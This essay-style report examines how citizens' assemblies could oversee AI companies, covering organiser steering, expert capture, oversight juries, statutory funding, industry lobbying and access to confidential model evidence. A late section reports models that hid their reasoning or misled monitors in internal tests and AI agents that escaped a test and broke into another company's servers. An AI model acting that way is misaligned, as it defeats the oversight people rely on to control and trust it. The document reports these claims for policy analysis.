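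Eoin Carolan, a constitutional scholar at University College Dublin, was harsher in a 2015 article whose abstract appears in Equality by Lot's *Carolan* (2020). He examined how the Irish organisers handled membership, the agenda, expert advice and evidence, and found their approach opaque and apparently improvised, with too little attention to the risk that elites would manipulate it. A critique of procedure can show that manipulation would have been easy, but not that it happened.

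Briefing papers have a similar effect to witnesses, but nobody can cross-examine them. A briefing can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a paper might report that a company found no dangerous abilities in its new model without mentioning that the company spent only two days looking. Timing also matters. The French members received estimates of how much each measure would cut emissions only days before the final vote. The estimates used a scale from low to high and did not cover the measures' combined effect, so nobody could tell whether the package met the 40% target.

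Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) connects this problem to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who showed why large groups can judge better than individuals. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the view of one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Real members fall somewhere in between, and the size of the group protects them less as they rely more on one briefing.

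The facilitators who run the discussions can shape them in ways that look like good manners. At the French convention, they steered members away from conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes, which would have shown how many people disagreed. In Ireland, opponents of same-sex marriage accepted that they had lost, but asked for a vote on protecting dissenters such as religious schools. O'Malley says the organisers closed the matter down without debate. Time was short, so it is hard to tell whether they were trying to save time or avoid an awkward vote.

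The Citizens Council of NICE, the body that issues guidance to the health service in England, shows how much deliberation depends on the design of meetings. For *Citizens at the Centre* (2006), Davies, Wetherell and Barnett analysed 64 hours of video and audio recordings, along with their own observations. They found that real deliberation was fragile and intermittent. NICE changed the format after the first meeting, in November 2002, and deliberation increased perceptibly. The redesign seems to have given members more room to deliberate, but a host could also use its control over the format to restrict them.

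This kind of close observation can show how a conversation goes wrong, but not whether the Council would have given different advice under another host. *Reframing citizen deliberation*, the study's concluding chapter, also draws on only four meetings of one council. NICE both organised the Council and received its advice, an arrangement that would be much more troubling if an AI regulator ran the citizen body meant to check it.

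Staff influence the outcome most directly through drafting. Between the French sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers put them into legal language. The final report ran to 460 pages. Giraudet and colleagues judge that some measures, such as those on buildings, strongly reflected the experts' views, while others, such as lower speed limits on motorways, were far from what most experts had suggested.

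Members then voted on the measures in 44 blocks of up to 13 each, under rules they had learned only a few hours earlier. If most members liked four measures in a block and disliked a fifth, they could reject the fifth only by giving up the other four, so it would probably pass. All but one of the blocks passed, nearly all with at least 85% of the vote. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block helped produce these figures, although members also trusted the groups that had drafted the measures.

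One of the convention's recommendations suited its hosts. The convention met at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a consultative chamber that President Macron had talked of replacing. Its final report recommended turning the council into a chamber for citizen participation, although this had no obvious connection to emissions. The recommendation may reflect the hosts' influence, or members may have enjoyed the experience and wanted others to have it too, and an observer in the room would struggle to tell which.

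Whoever handles the follow-up can change the result after the members finish their work. In Ireland, 53% of the Convention's members wanted to replace the constitutional offence of blasphemy with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and only 38% wanted to remove it without a replacement. The government held a referendum on removal, which passed. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, traced all 28 recommendations for constitutional change made by the Convention and the Citizens' Assembly that followed it. Only three led to an amendment, and governments tended to favour proposals that left parliamentary majorities with more power. Doyle and Walsh advised the later assembly, so they are not opponents of such bodies.

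Lobbyists are also likely to concentrate on what happens after a citizen body makes its recommendations. According to the Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, business did not take the climate convention very seriously at first. Once Macron promised to send its proposals to parliament unfiltered, industries began an all-out campaign to weaken the resulting bill. *Consensus Without Consequence* (Weil, 2026) finds that citizens' assemblies generally leave unresolved how their recommendations will become lasting policy. An AI company could therefore ignore a weak citizen body and lobby the ministry that replies to it. If the secretariat decides whether a company has kept its promises, lobbyists will target the secretariat too.

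French members did resist steering when they saw it. Of 136 who answered a survey at the first session, 72 supported raising the carbon tax. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists about the tax, and the subject never returned to the agenda. Prominent organisers also encouraged the convention to send its technical proposals to a referendum, but members refused by majorities of 60 to 80%.

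Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers had significant input but left members free to choose. That is fair for the carbon tax and the referendum, which members knew were controversial, but less certain for the division into five groups, because people seldom resist a choice they have not noticed. The carbon tax also shows that members themselves can steer the outcome, since a handful of loud members removed an option that more than half of those surveyed had initially supported.

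### Experts with ties to the companies

Choosing witnesses is harder for AI than for climate change. Most climate scientists do not work for oil companies, but many of the people who best understand how a frontier model behaves have helped build one, as current or former employees of a company that the citizen body would oversee. Others rely on these companies for grants, computing power or early access to models. Both groups may be honest and still share the industry's assumptions about which risks are serious and which tests are good enough.

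Bagg describes "information capture", in which professional regulators who depend on an industry for information often end up favouring it by default. He sees no reason why randomly chosen citizens would be less susceptible. The existing proposals do little to prevent this. Frazier, for example, would have industry experts help compile his Council's training material.

It makes more sense to match witnesses to questions than to exclude everyone with a company connection. A company engineer can explain how a test works, but should not be the only witness on whether the company ran it properly. A blanket exclusion would remove many of the people who could explain a suspicious test result and give more weight to campaign groups, which have aims of their own.

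In *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?*, Pielke recalls a warning he published with two colleagues more than a decade ago. They argued that deliberation led by experts could become government by experts, presented in democratic language. In AI, those experts might also be paid by the companies under discussion, so a company could gain public approval for a decision that its own specialists had shaped.

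### Judging conduct and making rules

Bagg offers the most developed argument about when citizens chosen by lot can resist capture. He begins with three advantages they have over elected or appointed officials. No company can influence who is picked. Members do not need to please anyone to advance their careers, unlike a regulator hoping for a well-paid industry job. They are also less likely to share the blind spots of the political class, because they do not belong to it.

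Bagg thinks the drawbacks of a citizen legislature would outweigh its advantages. Laws draw on the same budget and affect one another, so a competent legislator has to understand many subjects. That takes years of training, and Bagg, like Owen and Smith, expects long-serving members to become insiders. Shorter terms would make members more dependent on the people who brief them. Giving each panel a single subject would not solve the problem, because someone behind the scenes would then have to decide which subjects matter most.

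Bagg thinks oversight is easier because citizens judge one decision against a standard that lawmakers have already set. He proposes "citizen oversight juries", which would sit for a few days or weeks. Service would be compulsory, so that juries did not consist only of people with a special interest in the subject. An outside group could challenge an official ruling before a jury, or the law could require a jury to review every ruling of a certain kind, such as the approval of a very large merger. Advocates for each side would argue over whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public interest. If the jury found that they had, it could overturn the ruling or refer it to judges, experts or legislators.

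Members need less teaching because the question is narrow. They get their information from advocates who openly represent a side, so nobody can present a partisan briefing as neutral background.

The case is theoretical, supported mainly by comparison with ordinary trial juries, and Bagg calls for testing it in practice. He worries most that another body with a veto would obstruct reform. In AI oversight, if a company could ask a jury to strike down a new safety rule on the ground that its rivals had lobbied for it, the jury might protect companies from their regulator.

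Whether AI oversight suits Bagg's model depends on the task:

| Task | Where the question comes from | Standard for judging it | Fit with Bagg's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a regulator favour a company when it approved a model? | A complaint, or an automatic review | A legal test set beforehand | Very close |
| Did a company run a safety test it had promised? | A complaint | The company's written promise | Close |
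| Is a particular model safe enough to release? | The planned release | A risk limit, if lawmakers have set one | Partial |
| Which constitution should AI models follow? (Frazier) | Candidates submitted by outsiders | Members' own values | Weak |
| What limits should the whole industry obey? (One Project) | Members and staff | Members' own values | Very weak |

The second task works only if the company's promise is precise. Jurors can decide whether a company ran a named test before a certain date. If the company promised only to test "responsibly", jurors first have to decide what the word means, and the people briefing them regain much of their influence. Judging whether a model is safe enough has the same weakness unless someone else has already set the acceptable level of risk.

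Bagg designed his juries mainly to check public officials, but AI companies are private. He thinks the principle could extend to people with great private power, and cites a proposal for citizen juries that would investigate tax avoidance by the very rich. Extending it to AI companies seems reasonable as long as a law gives the jury a clear standard to apply.

Equality by Lot's *Bagg* (2022) objects that Bagg's jury model is too modest, because oversight could mean a body with broad powers against corruption, which would make and enforce radical rules about politicians' connections with powerful interests. The objection is fair about how much Bagg's juries could achieve, but a body that wrote such rules would be making law, so it would need the long training that Bagg considers dangerous.

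Permanence is a more serious problem for the bodies proposed for AI. Bagg's jurors are hard to corrupt partly because they serve too briefly for anyone to get to know them. He would allow some panels several months to review an entire agency, but members of a standing body might serve for two or three years. A possible compromise is for the standing body to track promises and receive complaints, then send each serious case to a new jury. The staff who screen complaints could still suppress an inconvenient one, so they should publish every complaint they reject, with reasons, and a minority of members should be able to demand a hearing.

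### Safeguards on staff, witnesses and lobbying

Members could control their own agenda, as Ostbelgien's council already does to a large extent. Citizens had much less control in France, where the governance committee had two citizens and 15 other members. The two citizens changed at every session, so they could not outvote the organisers or learn how the committee worked. A better rule would let members add or remove subjects by vote. The vote should be secret and follow a proper debate, to stop a few angry people from deciding for everyone, as they seem to have done with the carbon tax.

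Control over staff appointments matters at least as much. The French prime minister nominated the two co-chairs of the governance committee for the Citizens' Convention on Climate. The convention described itself as independent and impartial, but one co-chair ran the think tank Terra Nova and the other ran the European Climate Foundation. Someone can be independent of the government and still have strong views on the subject.

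Members of an AI body could instead choose the head of the secretariat for a fixed term, renewable only by another vote. New members would know little about the director's record, and most of what they heard would come from the director's own staff. Former members could help by reporting how the secretariat had treated them. But members should not be able to dismiss a director at will, because a director afraid of losing the job might hide unwelcome evidence from them.

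Opposing experts are probably the most useful protection against slanted evidence. They should question each other in front of members, which the French experts could not do, and see the briefing papers early enough to add a written reply. However, two skilled advocates can make a settled question look open, and a company can usually afford a better advocate than its critics can. Sometimes all the available experts agree, as they did about Ireland's electoral system. Staff could then ask one of them to make the best case for the other side, though an expert arguing against their own opinion may not try very hard.

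A separate auditor could watch the process without taking part in the debate. In France, three guarantors did a version of this, monitoring the fairness of the discussions and reporting after each session. But Giraudet and colleagues saw one guarantor give members an opinion on particular measures. An auditor for an AI body should offer no opinions on AI policy, and should have access to staff meetings and discarded drafts of briefing papers, where steering is least visible. Neither the secretariat nor the regulator should choose the auditor.

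Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention*, written by two of the French organisers, calls for legal guarantees of organisers' independence, varied information and openness. In Ireland, a panel at the Royal Irish Academy also recommended transparency about who chooses the questions and experts. Openness allows outsiders to spot patterns across cycles that members, who see only one, would miss.

Every witness and member of staff should declare their interests, since doing so takes little effort. Declarations should cover past employers, research funding, shares, privileged access to models and links to campaign groups. Staff should also publish a log of their meetings with lobbyists. But members cannot judge from a declaration how far to discount what they hear. If nearly every witness has some link to an AI company, members may stop paying attention to the declarations.

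Limits on later employment are more important for staff than for members. Selection by lottery protects members from career pressure, but the secretariat's staff are career professionals with skills that AI companies want. A director who hopes to join one of those companies has the same incentive as any other regulator to avoid upsetting it. A ban of perhaps two years on working for the companies overseen would weaken that incentive. It would also discourage some well-qualified people from applying, so the body might have to pay former staff during the ban.

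Members need a lighter rule on later employment, though some do develop career ambitions. At least six members of the French convention later joined leading political parties and ran for election. A former member of an AI body might become valuable to a company as a spokesperson. Banning members from the whole industry would be unfair to a software engineer who was drawn at random. The rule could let members return to their previous work but stop companies from hiring them to lobby the body they have just left.

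## Dependence on funders and the remedy of statutory funding

Members of a standing citizen body may choose its director and witnesses, but someone else has to pay for both, which gives critics another reason to expect capture. The funder can withdraw the money, and staff who fear for their jobs will try not to annoy the funder. If the funder has a stake in AI policy, the body will lean towards the funder's side even if nobody asks it to.

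The usual remedy is statutory funding, which replaces grants, donations and discretionary ministry funding with money guaranteed by law. How well it works depends on how hard the law is to change and how easily someone can leave the money out of a budget.

### How a funder influences a body without giving orders

A funder can influence citizen oversight by choosing which questions to pay for. Suppose a foundation that fears an AI catastrophe pays for a panel on dangerous capabilities, and a software company pays for one on AI in schools. Both panels could be fair, but the public still wouldn't learn what citizens think about job losses, because nobody funded a panel on that subject.

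Short grants add to the pressure. Staff with one year's money have to start seeking the next year's within months, perhaps just as the body publishes its first findings. A director who wants the grant renewed can guess which subjects would make the funder uncomfortable and postpone them, even if the funder has never complained. The guess may be wrong, and the body then avoids a subject the funder would have been happy for it to discuss. The threat of closure has the same effect, whether or not the funder ever carries it out.

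Some organisers describe this pressure themselves. Curato's *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* summarises a study she and Lucy Parry based on 62 interviews with people in the field. Some said they had felt compelled to accept projects with narrow remits, too little time or predetermined outcomes, because refusing could endanger their organisation's finances. The interviews cannot show how often this changed a panel's conclusions, but the interviewees had little reason to invent doubts about their own work.

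Involve, the British charity that ran the climate assembly described below, lists its larger contracts for 2025/26 in *Who funds us*. They include £1,069,157 and £514,020 from the national research funding agency, £106,114 from a borough council and £93,284 from the government's energy department. Each contract pays for a particular project, so the charity has to keep winning new ones. MacDonald-Nelson and colleagues want funders of permanent assemblies to judge success over years and decades instead of project cycles. Longer grants would reduce the pressure to please funders, but funders would still choose what to support.

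### Companies, foundations, ministries and legislatures

AI companies have plenty of money but also the most obvious conflict of interest. A company that paid for checks on its own promises could end the checks by ending the payments. If several companies paid together, no single one could do this, but they might all want weak rules for the industry.

Philanthropic foundations usually have no AI product to sell, but some have firm views on AI risk. A foundation that wanted development to slow down might stop funding a citizen body that kept approving new models. Company money can also reach campaigns for tighter rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a political network that favours stronger AI safeguards, on condition that the nonprofit spent none of it on elections. Anyone tracing the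 interests behind a grant would therefore need to check where the grant-maker's own money came from.

A ministry answers to elected politicians, but it has its own policies to defend. The ministry most likely to fund an AI body may also be responsible for attracting AI investment, and it can often trim a discretionary budget without a vote. A legislature has to vote to cut the budget, which gives opposition parties a chance to object. In Ostbelgien, the council decides how many assemblies to hold, but parliament sets their budget. Parliamentary funding is probably the best of these arrangements, although a majority that dislikes the body's findings can still cut its budget.

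### The mixed budget of Climate Assembly UK

A body with several funders could be less dependent on any one of them. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people chosen by lot to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, but the Commons paid £120,000 of the £520,000 budget. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation and the European Climate Foundation gave £200,000 each and, according to Climate Assembly UK, had no say in how the assembly was designed or run.

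This arrangement drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of climate policy. In *Getting Climate Citizens' Assemblies Right*, Mellier and Wilson (2020) considered it good value for Parliament but thought that raising 77% of the budget from foundations cast doubt on the government's commitment. Pile (2021) objected to the foundations themselves in *The UK Climate Assembly*, a paper for the Global Warming Policy Forum, which opposes much of Britain's climate policy. The European Climate Foundation had provided most of the 2019 budget of the group that handled the British assembly's outreach, and the foundation's head had co-chaired the governance committee of the French climate convention. Both foundations were also leading donors to Green Alliance, which had campaigned for a national assembly. One of the four experts who oversaw the evidence had written a report for Green Alliance.

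Pile therefore does not simply accept the statement that the foundations had no say. But *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that Parliament supplied the topics and priorities and approved the four experts. Parliament's science office proposed the advisory panels, one of which included the main business lobby. Most assembly members thought the information was balanced. Parliament commissioned this evaluation and paid part of its cost, and members' impressions are weak evidence that nobody steered them. Still, the evaluation describes who made each decision, while Pile shows connections without showing that either foundation changed a briefing.

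Pile also complains that members could not question the net zero target itself. That restriction came from Parliament, which had already put the target into law.

The connections still matter, because if a foundation has spent years financing the groups from which organisers recruit speakers, its views can reach an assembly through them even if it never intervenes. The foundations' money also affected the assembly's size, since £120,000 alone would have paid for a much smaller one. If foundations with known views on AI risk paid three-quarters of an AI body's budget, any company that disliked a finding could make Pile's argument. The argument might be unfair, but it would do particular damage to the assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, whose value depends on rivals believing its findings.

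### Oregon's commission without a budget

Oregon's legislators created a citizen institution, the Citizens' Initiative Review, but left its funding to donors. In each review, about two dozen voters chosen by lot study a ballot measure and write a statement about it for the official voters' guide. State law provides for a permanent commission to oversee these panels.

The commission had no permanent staff posts, according to the Oregon Legislature's budget papers for 2013–15. It hired help by contract, and a state health licensing agency supported its work for the 2012 election. A private nonprofit, Healthy Democracy Oregon, raised the money. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Contributions to Citizens’ Initiative Review Commission; prohibitions; disclosure* (2021) let the commission accept money from almost any public or private source, including money with conditions consistent with its duties. Political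 committees could not contribute, which excluded some of the most partisan donors but did not provide other funding in their place.

Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 755* (2019) proposed an endowment whose investment earnings would support the commission. A 2023 bill would have abolished the commission and repealed the laws governing it, but those laws remain in force. Although the commission is permanent in law, Oregon Revised Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026) still requires it to determine, at least four months before each general election in an even-numbered year, whether it has enough money to do its job.

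### How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

Regular public funding would have solved Oregon's immediate problem, but the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had such funding and still closed. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to provide unbiased advice on technology. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. It resembled an AI oversight body in that it studied technical subjects for non-specialists and had no power to compel anyone to act, although its members were not citizens chosen by lot.

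After control of Congress changed in 1995, committee chairmen planned to close the Office of Technology Assessment by giving it no money in the next budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. They presented this as part of a wider effort to cut spending. The institute's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) puts the legislative branch's budget at $2.4 billion, from which Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million. Closing the office would save less than 1% of the budget, or about a ninth of the proposed cut.

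The House voted to keep $15 million for the office's work and move that work to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate wanted to end it. On 20 July, senators set aside an amendment to save the office by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). A week later, negotiators from both chambers agreed to close it. Members then had to vote on the spending bill as a whole, so they could not save the office without rejecting the rest of the bill, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995).

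The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it had won wide praise for its impartial advice. It was little known to the public, according to Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. Congress was able to close it without repealing its founding law, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* notes. A later bill to revive the office with $20 million a year failed. Another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office, eventually took over some of the work but produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

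The episode is strong evidence against relying on a statute that creates a body but leaves its funding to an annual vote. It is weaker evidence about longer funding guarantees, because the office never had one. It also does not show that Congress was punishing the office for its findings. The budget-cutting explanation is plausible, but a hostile legislature could defund a body in the same way and give the same reason.

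### Four forms of statutory funding

A fixed appropriation, in which the legislature votes a stated sum each year, is closest to how the OTA was funded. The alternatives either make that vote less frequent or draw the money from outside the general budget.

| Form | How it works | Who can still cut it | How visible a cut would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed appropriation | The legislature votes a sum each year | The majority, by reducing or omitting the sum | Low, because it is one line in a large bill |
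| Multi-year settlement | A law sets the budget for several years, with increases for inflation | The majority, at renewal or by changing the law early | High before renewal, lower at renewal |
| Levy on AI developers | Companies pay a compulsory charge into a public fund reserved for the body | The majority, by lowering the charge, capping spending or diverting the fund | High for a change to the charge, lower for a spending cap |
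| Endowment | The body lives on the returns from a large initial sum | The majority, by reclaiming the capital, or financial markets, through poor returns | High if legislators take the capital, low if inflation erodes it |

A multi-year funding settlement should not expire just after the body is due to report on something important, or members will face the same pressure as staff on short grants. The law could also provide that last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation, unless the legislature votes separately to change it. Leaving the body's funding out of a spending bill would then not cut it. A majority could still repeal the rule, since a legislature can normally undo what an earlier one enacted, but it would have to do so openly.

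An endowment would free the body from annual budgets, but investing it in the general stock market would create a conflict of interest. The fund would own shares in AI companies, so the body would lose money when its criticism lowered their value. Excluding those shares would be simple but might reduce returns.

### An illustrative budget for a levy

A levy would make the industry pay for oversight without letting any company decide whether to contribute. The French climate convention gives a rough idea of the cost. Mellier and Wilson put its budget at $6.34 million for 150 members and eight weekend sessions, or about $5,300 each per weekend. Climate Assembly UK cost about $1,000 per member per weekend, but half its weekends were short online sessions.

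The example below assumes a national body of 100 members who meet one weekend a month. It raises the French figure to $7,000 to allow for inflation and adds a technical staff much larger than Ostbelgien's. The other amounts are assumptions too.

| Item | Basis | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 100 members × 12 weekends × $7,000 | $8.4 million |
| Permanent staff | 30 people × $250,000, including overheads | $7.5 million |
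| Witnesses and technical tests | Allowance | $4.0 million |
| Independent auditor | Allowance | $1.1 million |
| **Running costs** | | **$21.0 million** |
| Reserve | Annual contribution | $4.0 million |
| **Total levy** | | **$25.0 million** |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025. Raising $25 million from that would take about 61 cents of every $1,000 in revenue. By some measures the market has since passed $100 billion, which would lower the rate to 25 cents or less. Limiting the levy to companies that build frontier models would raise the rate somewhat, but they could still easily afford it.

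A charge set as a fixed percentage of revenue would be a mistake, because the body's income would fall in a slump and whenever it recommended something that slowed sales. The law should instead set the total and have the tax authority divide it among the companies in proportion to revenue. If the total were $25 million, a company with 40% of the revenue would pay $10 million. If that company left the market, the others would make up the difference, so it could not pressure the body by threatening to leave.

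If $4 million were added each year, the reserve would take just over five years to cover a full year's running costs. After that, the body could keep running for at least a year after a sudden cut, and members could finish and publish their current work. Covering the same running costs from an endowment would require $525 million, assuming an annual return of 4% after inflation. Few legislatures would set aside that much for an untested institution.

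### AI money and the legislators who would vote on it

American politics in 2025 and 2026 shows why advocates of citizen bodies prefer members with no campaigns to finance. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its main donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in industry donations to such committees and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

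The spending had mixed results. In a Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost.

Despite these defeats, the money may still influence legislators. Someone considering sponsoring an AI bill might remember what happened to Bores and drop the idea, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Stan reports that Leading the Future also put most of its general election spending into safe seats. Money can hardly change the result in a safe seat, so the donors may have wanted the winner's goodwill.

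Lobbying continues between elections. Estimates of its cost vary because they cover different companies and kinds of work. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* reports that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* finds that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

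AI developers' spending on lobbying has kept rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). At that rate, the four companies would spend more than twice the illustrative citizen body's cost each year.

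Choosing members by lot removes campaign donations but not lobbying. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites academics who think AI lobbyists gain an advantage over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits to lawmakers as education about a fast-moving technology. That approach might work even better on citizens who have just started learning about AI.

Statutory funding also leaves the body indirectly exposed to campaign money. A company could try to weaken the body by supporting legislators who favoured a smaller levy, without approaching any of the body's members. A long funding settlement would give the company fewer chances to do this, and a separate recorded vote on the levy would show which legislators had helped.

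But public exposure deters legislators from cutting a body's funding only if voters care. Mellier and Wilson cite a poll in which seven in ten French people had heard of their country's climate convention, while Elstub and colleagues found that public awareness of the British assembly was very low. Legislators would risk much more by cutting the funding of a body as well known as the French convention.

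## Lay members' access to confidential information about AI models

A citizen body with secure funding and honest staff could still fail because AI companies keep much of the evidence about their most capable models confidential. Critics argue that members who can't see this evidence have to rely on a company's own account of what its models can do, but that if members are given access, one of them will eventually leak something harmful. Background checks would reduce that risk, but they would also exclude so many people from the lottery that the members would no longer resemble the public.

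The worry about leaks is partly about how many people have access. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in any given year, through malice or carelessness, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 7% for a group of seven and 63% for a body of 100. Rotation adds to the risk because former members can leak too, and a body of 100 with two-year terms would seat 500 people in ten years.

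The 1% is invented, and some leaks would do little damage. How serious the objection is depends on what members would be holding.

### What companies keep secret and what an overseer needs

Companies have at least five kinds of information that they might reasonably refuse to publish.

| Kind of information | Example | Harm if it leaks | What an overseer usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | A model's instructions for making a pathogen more infectious | Possibly mass casualties, and nobody can undo it | Whether the model passed the danger threshold, but not the instructions |
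| Security weaknesses | A way to steal a model or switch off its safeguards | Serious until the company fixes the weakness | How serious it is, and whether and when the company fixed it |
| Trade secrets | A training method | Lost advantage over competitors | Usually little, unless the method affects safety |
| Unpublished test questions | A hidden set of tasks that measure hacking ability | Developers can train models on them, which spoils the test | What the test measures, who wrote it and the result |
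| Facts that move share prices | An unannounced delay to a major model | Insider trading, until the company announces it | Often the fact itself |

The information that could do the most harm is also the least useful to a lay overseer. A member deciding whether a company should have released a model needs to know whether it gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and how sure the testers were, but reading the instructions for making the weapon would not improve the decision. By contrast, members may need to know exactly why a company delayed a release, but a leak of that information does harm only until the company makes an announcement.

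It is harder to decide which trade secrets overseers should see. A company's methods for saving computing power have little to do with safety, but its methods for rewarding a model during training might affect it. If a method teaches models to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, an overseer needs to know about it, even if competitors would also want that information.

The five kinds of information often appear in the same document. One test report could describe a dangerous ability, reveal how the testers got past the safeguards, reproduce hidden test questions and explain why the company has postponed a launch. Someone has to read the whole report to decide which parts members can see, and at present that person usually works for the company.

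A body with a veto over releases would regularly need most of this information, while Frazier's Council could do most of its work from public documents. Members checking whether a company had run a promised test would need a dated record of the test and its result.

### What outsiders cannot see now

Outsiders currently know least about models that companies have built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem or the companies should stop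 training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A citizen reading this exchange would have to weigh anonymous warnings against general assurances. The number of sources makes the warnings hard to dismiss. But the report does not give the test results, and without them neither a reader nor a citizen body can tell how often the models escaped control or how realistic the tests were.

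Employees who might explain the evidence to outsiders have reasons to be careful. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

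The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared, which is the information OpenAI considers sensitive. The company may be right about the breach, but it decided what counted as sensitive, investigated the alleged violation and imposed the penalty. Other employees will have noticed, and if contact with an invited evaluator can become grounds for dismissal, few are likely to call a member of a citizens' assembly.

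### Who receives confidential reports under state law

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to give officials some of the information that the companies withhold from the public. California's law is already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three states, this information includes reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally.

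| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Who may read summaries of internal risks | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
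| What officials may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government or appropriate state agencies | Incident reports and risk summaries, to other government bodies | Incident reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government or appropriate state agencies |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |

All three states exempt these reports from public records requests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justifies the exemption on the ground that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

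A citizen body has no right to any of these reports. Its best chance of getting them would be in New York, where the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets officials share both incident reports and internal risk summaries with other governmental entities. A citizen body created by state law would probably count as one, but the office could still refuse. In California and Illinois, officials may share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", but the laws do not mention sharing internal risk summaries.

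New York's original bill would have given the Attorney General more access than the final law does, letting that official read companies' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law sends safety reports to a new office instead. Fees on developers pay for that office, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains, so there is already a precedent for charging the industry to fund its own oversight.

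Even with full access to the state's files, members would still have many questions. An incident report is only required to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The company itself provides the summaries of internal risk.

The laws also require most public disclosure only when a model is released. Under California's law, a company must publish the results of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model (makes it available to someone outside the company). If AI companies start keeping their best models for internal use, which Mills reports is under debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, they will not have to publish these results for those models, leaving only the confidential summaries.

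Illinois gives outsiders the most access to original evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

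The company then has to send the state only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not require companies to provide them. A private auditor will therefore often see more than the officials who enforce the law. The company also hires and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, but it can choose a different firm the following year.

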